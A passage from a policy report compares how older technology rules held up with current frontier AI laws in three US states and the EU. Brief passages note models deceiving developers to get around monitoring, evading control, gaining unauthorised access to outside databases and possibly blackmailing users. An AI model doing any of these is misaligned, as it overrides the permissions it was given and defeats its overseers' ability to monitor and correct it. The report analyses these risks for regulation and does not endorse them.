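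| US DNA-screening guidance, 2010 | an order for DNA | AI protein design | at most 16 | under-inclusion | updated software; funding rule of 2026 |
| US plant-pest rule, 1987 | use of plant-pest DNA | gene guns, then gene editing | 24 | under-inclusion, substitution, update lag | SECURE in 2020; old rule back after 2024 |
| US gun-dealer duties, 1968 | selling guns as a business | kits for home assembly | at most 49 | under-inclusion, substitution | wider reading of "firearm" in 2022 |
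| US machine-gun definition, 1934 | how the gun fires | bump stocks | 83 | under-inclusion, update lag | nothing; still in force |
| Canada's crop rule, 1990s | novel trait | gene editing | none yet | none clearly | guidance added in 2022 and 2023 |
| US Market Access Rule, 2010 | access to an exchange | machine learning | none yet | none clearly | still in force |
| EU trading rules (RTS 6), 2016 | trading by algorithm | machine learning | none yet | none clearly | guidance added in 2026 |
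| US select agent rules, 2002 | holding a listed organism | newly built organisms | unclear | under-inclusion | some engineered viruses added to the list |

The rules that came under strain within three years all regulated the technology rather than its users, but so did the machine-gun definition, which lasted longest. A rule seems to last longer when the property it regulates is closely tied to the danger. Firing repeatedly at one pull of the trigger is most of what makes a machine gun dangerous, whereas a bayonet mount adds almost nothing to a gun's danger. Canada's rule likewise depends on what a plant does, so gene editing did not disrupt it much.

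The trading rules are still young. The Market Access Rule has lasted 16 years, and the machine-gun definition also looked sound after its first 16 years.

Courts have ruled against restrictions on things (the bump-stock ban and SECURE) and against a restriction on a category of people (the gun ban that failed in *Hemani*).

### The claim that history favours regulating use

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, cites history to argue against rules on how companies develop AI. Writing for the firm, Perault (2025) says in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated technology by "how it's used, not how it's made". Perault's examples include TCP/IP and HTTP, the protocols behind the internet and the web, whose developers faced no special duties. The law also punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but doesn't dictate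 how hammers are made. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* makes a similar argument about railways, where American regulators dealt with rates and worker safety instead of tracks and switches.

This is too sweeping as a description of the past. Governments have regulated machine guns, encryption products and modified crops themselves. In 1893 Congress required railways to fit automatic couplers and power brakes, because coupling wagons by hand was killing workers. The internet doesn't fully fit the claim either, because the interception law requires carriers' networks to have certain capabilities.

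Perault's examples also come from technologies that seemed fairly safe. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer points out that the early internet posed no obvious threat to human safety or national security, and recommends it as a model only for AI that poses minimal risks. Governments may have left internet protocols alone because they saw little danger in them. If so, the example is no guide to how they should treat a dangerous technology.

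In the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated*, the firm's staff argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to get around and likely to become obsolete. The claim holds up better as a warning about what can go wrong than as a general rule. The key-length limits, the assault-weapon features and the plant-pest trigger each had at least one of these faults, but the machine-gun definition and Canada's crop rule count against the claim.

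However, the actor-centred rules that lasted apply before any harm is done, unlike Perault's model, the law of murder, which holds a person responsible after the act. Brokers have to block bad orders before they reach the exchange, and laboratories have to register before they receive a dangerous organism. RTS 6 requires firms to test their software before using it, which is partly a rule about development. The trading record therefore supports putting duties on firms, but gives little support for waiting until someone misuses the technology.

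Relying on existing law can also mean that the developer isn't held responsible for harm. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* explains that private contracts and user agreements settle most disputes over faulty software but do not cover physical injury or negligence. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, its software had failed to recognise her as someone crossing the road. Prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel but not the company.

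Andreessen Horowitz's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* gives priority to punishing harmful uses, but it also proposes that Congress consider requiring developers to disclose basic facts about their more powerful models.

### The claim that only control of the thing works

The opposite claim is that people will eventually misuse any dangerous capability that spreads, so governments have to control the technology itself. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for it. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Controlling nuclear materials is still the best way to stop countries from building these weapons, according to *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, an Arms Control Association book review.

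Nuclear materials are unusually easy to control. Harris's *Concluding Observations* explains that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Fewer than ten countries supplied the reactors or the technology for producing these materials.

The 1986 freeze on civilian machine guns, which kept them scarce and expensive for decades, is the closest parallel in the four regimes. The export limits on encryption software count against the claim, and so does the ban on devices that convert pistols to automatic fire, because people now print those devices at home.

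Even nuclear control depends on more than materials. Harris lists international inspections and American licence conditions for the facilities and individuals that handle the materials. Governments also could not tell from the materials alone which activities were peaceful. According to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, they argued over this in most proliferation crises and adopted the controls they could agree on instead of the most foolproof ones.

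Controlling objects achieves less when a capability depends on knowledge. Jonathan Tucker, editor of the book reviewed by the Arms Control Association, criticised older assessments of chemical and biological risks as "artifact-centric" because they concentrated on materials and equipment. One chapter describes how the insecticide Amiton became a military nerve agent only because people in government and industry worked to convert it. Experts can also take their knowledge abroad, which *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) raises as a problem for export controls on AI.

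### Conditions that helped rules last

Neither claim fits the whole record, because rules of both kinds have lasted and failed. Several other conditions seem to explain more.

How easily a technology can be copied is probably the most important factor in whether its rules held up. Vermeer finds that effective regimes concentrate on physical assets, because information is far harder to control. That helps explain why the machine-gun rules outlasted the encryption limits, and why the machine-gun rules weakened once the design for a conversion device could be shared as a computer file. Biology falls in between, because microbes copy themselves but growing and handling a dangerous one safely takes skill and a laboratory. Harris counts more than 125 pathogens and toxins under international export controls, many more than the few materials that matter for a nuclear bomb.

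Rules also hold up better when officials can find the people they regulate. The SEC can identify every broker with access to an exchange, and the Select Agent Program has a list of registered institutions. Nobody has a list of Americans who might sell a gun privately, so the dealer checks had a large gap long before anyone sold gun kits.

Concentrated supply helps only if customers need what the suppliers sell, as they needed telephone lines but not the Clipper chip.

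Rules last longer if someone can correct them. NIH loosened its Guidelines within two years of the evidence that they were too strict, while the EU will have taken 16 years to adapt its crop law to CRISPR. Crootof and Ard describe ways to build revision into a law, such as an expiry date or a regular review. Under the American ban on breaking digital copy protection, for example, people can seek exemptions every three years. The Market Access Rule needs less revision because each broker sets its own limits.

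The power to amend a rule is not enough. APHIS could rewrite its plant-pest rule without Congress, but it took nine years to do so after the bluegrass decision, and a court then threw out the new rule. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) draws on laws about steamboats, food and early cars to argue that regulation succeeds only if it includes technical expertise, central oversight and ways to adapt. That claim is too strong, since the machine-gun definition worked for some eight decades with very little adaptation.

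A government can risk getting a rule wrong if the harm can be repaired. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that forecasts about technology are so unreliable, and early laws so open to capture by industry, that the law "must not chase" technology. That advice is reasonable where a failure costs money and regulators can learn from it, as they did from Knight Capital's, but poor for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Waiting can also make a harmful product harder to remove. Crootof and Ard cite leaded petrol. Experts recognised its health risks in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists protected it from regulation for more than 50 years. The trading rules may look durable partly because the harm from their failures has been repairable.

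Vermeer emphasizes agreement between regulators and the people they regulate. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency warned that a cryptography conference would break arms-export rules, and Congress held hearings. The agency then began talks with universities in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited role for security reviews of research. The agreement broke down over the next two decades as businesses came to need encryption and felt shut out of decisions.

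Genetic research followed a similar course. Scientists kept to the pause on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of his country's regulations. He later went to prison.

Agreement helps, but it may partly result from the other conditions. A small group of researchers with little money at stake can agree more easily than a worldwide industry. Trading firms also have their own reason to accept order limits, since a faulty program can ruin them in an hour.

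### Lists that set the scope of duties

Many of the rules are hybrids. They use a list or definition of things to determine who is covered, but regulate mainly by imposing duties on people. The select agent rules, DNA screening and the machine-gun law all work this way.

Mistakes in the list do less harm under a hybrid system. Officials could drop three species of *Brucella* from the select agent list without changing the rest of the system. The 56-bit encryption threshold was out of date within a year as a limit on exports, but it has lasted for decades as a test of which products need classification.

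But a hybrid can still miss whatever its list or definition leaves out, such as a virus built from parts of unlisted ones.

Governments can also apply similar duties to different targets. In Harris's survey of biological controls, the American example restricts access to listed agents, a British law covers the facilities that hold them, and a Canadian law covers the people who handle them.

### Limits of the comparison

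Four regimes are a small sample, and these four are well known partly because of their failures. The rules for medicines, aircraft and cars might give a different picture. Most of the evidence is American, so it reflects an unusual constitution and unusually high gun ownership. The harms are also too different to compare directly, since three years of easy access to a pathogen would be a more serious failure than three years of weak encryption.

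No one can observe what would have happened without these rules. The machine-gun definition, for instance, may have lasted for reasons other than its wording. It is also debatable when each rule came under strain. Bump stocks were on sale before the Las Vegas shooting, so 83 years is a high estimate of how long the machine-gun definition held up before then.

The conditions that make a rule last are also matters of judgement. Tucker's team rated 14 emerging technologies on how governable they were, using factors such as maturity, speed of advance and reliance on hardware. Only one, a type of miniature chemical reactor, scored high on both governability and risk. The Arms Control Association's reviewer doubted that another group of experts would have given all the same ratings.

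The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) makes a broader objection to historical analogy. It calls the idea that regulators could have prevented past harms by acting early "anachronistic reasoning gone wild". Regulators at the time did not know, as we now do, which dangers would turn out to be real. This is a good reason to distrust stories in which the right rule was obvious from the start, but a weaker objection to comparing how rules performed once they existed.

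The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI and warns that each draws attention to some policies and away from others. Comparisons also depend heavily on how an author defines each technology. Vermeer's study classes genetic engineering as having no military use, but only because it treats synthetic biology and biological weapons as separate subjects. Vermeer concludes that none of the four technologies is a perfect match for AI. Hatz (2025) reviews research comparing AI with nuclear technology and still sees value in such comparisons, partly because they offer examples of failed governance.

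## Where frontier AI laws aim now

Most frontier AI laws are hybrids that, like the select agent rules, use a property of the model to determine which companies have duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws with nearly identical triggers. The EU's AI Act treats developers of powerful models similarly and has separate rules for firms that use AI. Congress has passed no comparable law.

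### The trigger the three states share

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a leading AI chip of 2023 would need almost 8,000 years to do that much work, and a cluster of 30,000 such chips about 96 days.

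The developer must count the operations used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change it makes afterwards. A company that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers its model. Inference compute, such as that used to answer customers, doesn't count.

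A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts training one and intends to use that much compute. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A retailer with $50 billion in sales has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. The definitions therefore combine an artefact-centred compute test with an actor-centred revenue test.

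New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill set a threshold of $100 million in company spending on computing. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces that test with California's. Some later summaries, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, still list the $100 million test.

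Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the act's thresholds "materially identical" to those in the other two states.

### What the state laws require

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Most of the harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI fall outside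 this definition because they affected people one at a time.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. When the company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months, so the laws apply to some models that the public never sees.

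The main differences between the states are in timing and enforcement:

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | no | every two years | every year |
| Annual outside audit | no | no | yes |
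| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. But the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, because developers offer the same models nationwide.

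The laws let each company choose its own danger thresholds and precautions rather than specifying how safe a model must be. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious legal department could respond by promising less in that framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to collect evidence while AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design the precautions and makes them disclose enough for officials to check. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Felix Moses is less satisfied. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), he points out that developers write most of the disclosures themselves, and he wants outside evaluators to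 have more access.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer might not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

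### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

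The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, directs the auditor to determine whether a company has substantially complied with the Act's transparency requirements. Those requirements include following the company's own framework, so an auditor could approve a company that carefully followed a weak one. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or financial independence.

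California has been building its own AI auditing system without requiring developers to use it. Moses describes two recent laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed to go much further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that his plan includes baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency power to shut down AI systems, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The shutdown power would apply to an AI system itself, while the cap would limit what developers do with one. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to the plan.

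### The EU's rules for models

The EU AI Act has two sets of duties for developers, which it calls providers. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of many open-weight models do not have to keep the documentation or give information to those firms.

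The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test the models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

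The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria. In the American states, by contrast, training compute determines whether the law applies.

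The Commission can also change the threshold to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware, unless the European Parliament or Council objects. State agencies in California and New York have less power. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new AI office can require additional disclosures, but the 10²⁶ threshold is written into the statute.

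California's legislators recognized that their threshold might eventually miss some dangerous models. They wrote in the law's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can look minor but have often blocked legislation. The tenfold difference between the EU's and the states' compute thresholds is one such disagreement, although a company large enough to be affected will probably plan for the lower threshold.

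### The EU's rules for deployers and the 2026 delays

The AI Act's rules for deployers depend mainly on what they use AI for. A bank that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness is deploying a "high-risk" system. This classification doesn't depend on training compute, so it applies whether the system runs on a frontier model or a much simpler one. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs.

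Most of these duties have not started. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk systems built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*.

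COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment left the rules already in force unchanged and banned two more practices from 2 December 2026. It also notes that the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, still applied from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement.

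The delay therefore mostly affected rules about use. The rules about powerful models, which critics of development rules consider harder to write, started roughly on time.

### Five cases

The table shows how the laws would treat five imaginary companies once all their provisions are in force. Each company operates in the three states and the EU.

| Company | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
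| Large firm with a model at 3 × 10²⁶ | all duties | general and systemic-risk duties |
| Start-up with a model at 1.5 × 10²⁶ and revenue of $40 million | basic report, incident reports, no misleading statements | general and systemic-risk duties |
| Large firm whose biggest model is at 4 × 10²⁵ | none | general and systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Large firm that distils a model at 2 × 10²⁶ into a small one at 5 × 10²⁴ | all duties for the big model, probably none for the small one | general duties for the small model, and more if the Commission designates it |
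| Business that builds an agent on another firm's model | none | depends on what the agent does |

The American state laws require the start-up to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty provisions in all three mention only large frontier developers. A state would have to use some other law to punish the start-up for ignoring those duties. California does let safety staff sue the start-up if it retaliates against them for reporting dangers. The exemption would end if a large company bought control of the start-up, because the revenue test counts affiliates.

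A start-up like this is plausible because investors can fund a huge training run years before a company earns much. The states spared such firms the cost of a full compliance programme, but the EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties.

The state laws don't cover the third company, because it has used only 40% of the compute they set as a threshold. This holds however high its revenue, and even if its model outperforms a rival's trained with 10²⁶ operations. If the company adds 7 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, its total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and it takes on all the duties of a large frontier developer. Even before that training, the model was at four times the EU's threshold.

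### Distillation and borrowed models

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Developers usually have the larger model produce many answers and then train the smaller one on them. The smaller model may keep much of the larger one's ability while using far less compute.

None of the state laws mentions distillation. They count compute from "the original training run", and the small model has its own run. If the firm in the table uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations for that run, the most natural reading leaves out the 2 × 10²⁶ used to train the larger model. The earlier training could count if the firm instead cut the large model down and retrained what was left, because that looks more like a "material modification" of an existing model.

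Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that New York's original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for a chip like the one described earlier, computing for the small model would have cost about $7 million, so the bill would have covered it. The amended Act has no such clause, and a court could take the deletion as evidence that legislators meant to exclude distilled models.

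The EU's count is wider because a recital to the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. If the large model used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to produce the answers, the small model's total would be 7 × 10²⁴. That is still below 10²⁵, so the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could designate the model if it were capable enough, a power the states don't have.

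The firm is still a large frontier developer because of its bigger model, so its existing framework may influence how it handles the small one. An outsider who distilled the same model through a paid online service would have no duties under the state laws.

The business with the agent is in a similar position. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York. California's wording implies the same, because a frontier developer has to use enough compute itself. A business could even fine-tune another firm's frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. The engrossed Illinois bill is less clear, because it refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the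 threshold, and compute from the original training run counts toward that threshold. Courts will probably read it like California's law, because Illinois copied the rest so closely.

If the agent causes a disaster, the business may learn of it before the model's developer does. The state laws let the business report the incident, as any member of the public can, but do not require it to.

In the EU, a business that builds an AI agent on another company's model counts as the provider of an AI system, and its customers are deployers. An agent that answers questions about opening hours has to disclose that it is an AI. An agent that ranks job applicants will be classed as high-risk from December 2027, and both the business and the employers who use it will have duties. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, the business would normally take on the duties of a model provider only if it modified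 the model using more than a third of the original training compute, which few businesses could afford.

### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed bipartisan proposal is a House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls it the Great American AI Act and dates it to early June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

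That wording would probably suspend the three state laws, which apply to companies because they train models. State laws on how people use AI might survive. The draft would thus divide power between the federal government and the states according to whether a law regulates development or use. Courts would have to decide which of the two a given law regulates, and a rule about chatbot design could be hard to classify.

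Khan reports that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, proposed the same week, instead recommends "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the approach of recent and pending state laws.

A Senate draft relies on a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The duty concerns conduct and has no list of required steps to go out of date, but a company may not learn what was reasonable until a court decides, after the harm has occurred. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is also pending in the House.

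The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, targets the technology itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of traits matters most in practice because it determines whether the ban would apply to existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

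None of these proposals has become law. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want stricter regulation, but the president, who favours light regulation, could veto any bill. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opportunity for a modest law.

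California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York, this option applies to incident reports. Illinois also requires that the federal standard mandate outside audits at least as strict as its own.

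### The White House accord

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a federal review framework for frontier AI models. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls it the first such framework, and Latham & Watkins describe the review as voluntary.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The accord covers more than its title suggests. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, without changing the legal definition.

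The accord's commitments are voluntary, so they apply to a company when it signs rather than when it meets a legal criterion. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

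These companies should therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord doesn't bind developers that haven't signed it, such as the start-up in the table, and signatories that break it face no statutory fine. The accord's value will depend heavily on the January standards and on how much the auditors publish.

The government has used compulsory powers at least once. Lawfare reports that it applied export controls to an AI model for the first time, having previously controlled only the chips that train models. The developer could not determine its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, but customers who had lost access could switch to it immediately.

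The administration also opposes state regulation. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite strong White House objections, and Moses reports that a Justice Department task force's targets include California's AI laws.

### China

China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, but not to those that develop models only for their own use. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures have no compute threshold. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).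 Export controls proposed in October would also regulate the technology itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

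## What the earlier regimes imply for frontier AI law

Most frontier AI laws cover models trained with compute above a set threshold and place heavier duties on companies with high revenue. Critics would prefer laws based on how people use AI, or on the company alone. The earlier regimes offer evidence on each approach, although the most obvious comparison, between compute thresholds and the old limits on encryption key length, is partly misleading.

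### SB 1047 and the case for a compute threshold

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the best-known American attempt at a model-based law. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such harm. Companies would also have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

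*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* records that the May 2024 version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model of 2024. The second test would have kept covering models of that ability even as better algorithms let developers train them with fewer operations. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with a cost test, which excluded cheaper models by requiring that a newly trained model also use more than $100 million worth of computing.

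Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that the bill could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ compute threshold and lighter duties, so the threshold alone was evidently not enough to make him veto a bill.

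Defenders see the threshold as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto, proposes testing every model above it for dangerous capabilities and restricting only those that fail. Testing every new model would be ruinous for start-ups. Other filters, such as the number of users, work only after release, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert review. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to make both the number and the metric replaceable.

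This defence is good if dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, but it is weaker once other developers can reproduce those capabilities cheaply.

### The case for regulating use

A single general-purpose model can write children's stories, screen tenants and find software flaws. Wang and colleagues argue that such uses share little except technical features like size, which are a poor guide to harm. A disinformation bot may need little compute, while a harmless climate model may need a great deal. Tests are also more informative for a particular use. An evaluator can check how well a hiring tool makes its intended predictions, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check.

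*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how successive British governments left AI to existing regulators. A 2022 policy paper proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", but ChatGPT appeared a few months later and raised doubts about whether this was enough. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful systems but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. They recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced developers.

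Regulating use is not always less burdensome than regulating the technology. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, a Texas bill considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill was unusually broad, and a tighter definition of a "decision" would have avoided that result.

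Their more serious objection is that some dangers are already in the model when the user gets it. A user can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training, let alone fix it, so it makes little sense to give users compliance duties as a way of protecting them from a model that might blackmail them.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large developers themselves. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They expect the group of leading companies and their spending to change more slowly than the models, and they think legislators can follow budgets more easily than training methods.

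One argument for regulating AI developers rather than each system compares them to banks. Regulators can approve each drug because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A safe financial product, however, can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, since it needs continuous protection against new attacks.

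Entity-based regulation can also cover matters that are not properties of any model, such as how a company vets its staff or guards a valuable algorithm. It avoids disputes over what counts as a new model, because the company would report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies at regular intervals, whether they came from a new model or a change to an old one.

The trading rules support this approach, because duties on identifiable firms kept working when those firms adopted machine learning. But a trading firm loses its own money when its software fails, as Knight Capital did. An AI developer may lose little when a stranger misuses its model, so it has less reason to set itself strict limits.

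Ball and Ramakrishnan accept mixed designs as a sensible intermediate step, including laws that use a compute threshold to decide which companies are covered and then place duties on the whole company. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of roughly this kind.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

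Until recently, the usual estimate of r was close to 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which makes r about 2.7. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho put his best guess at 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate.

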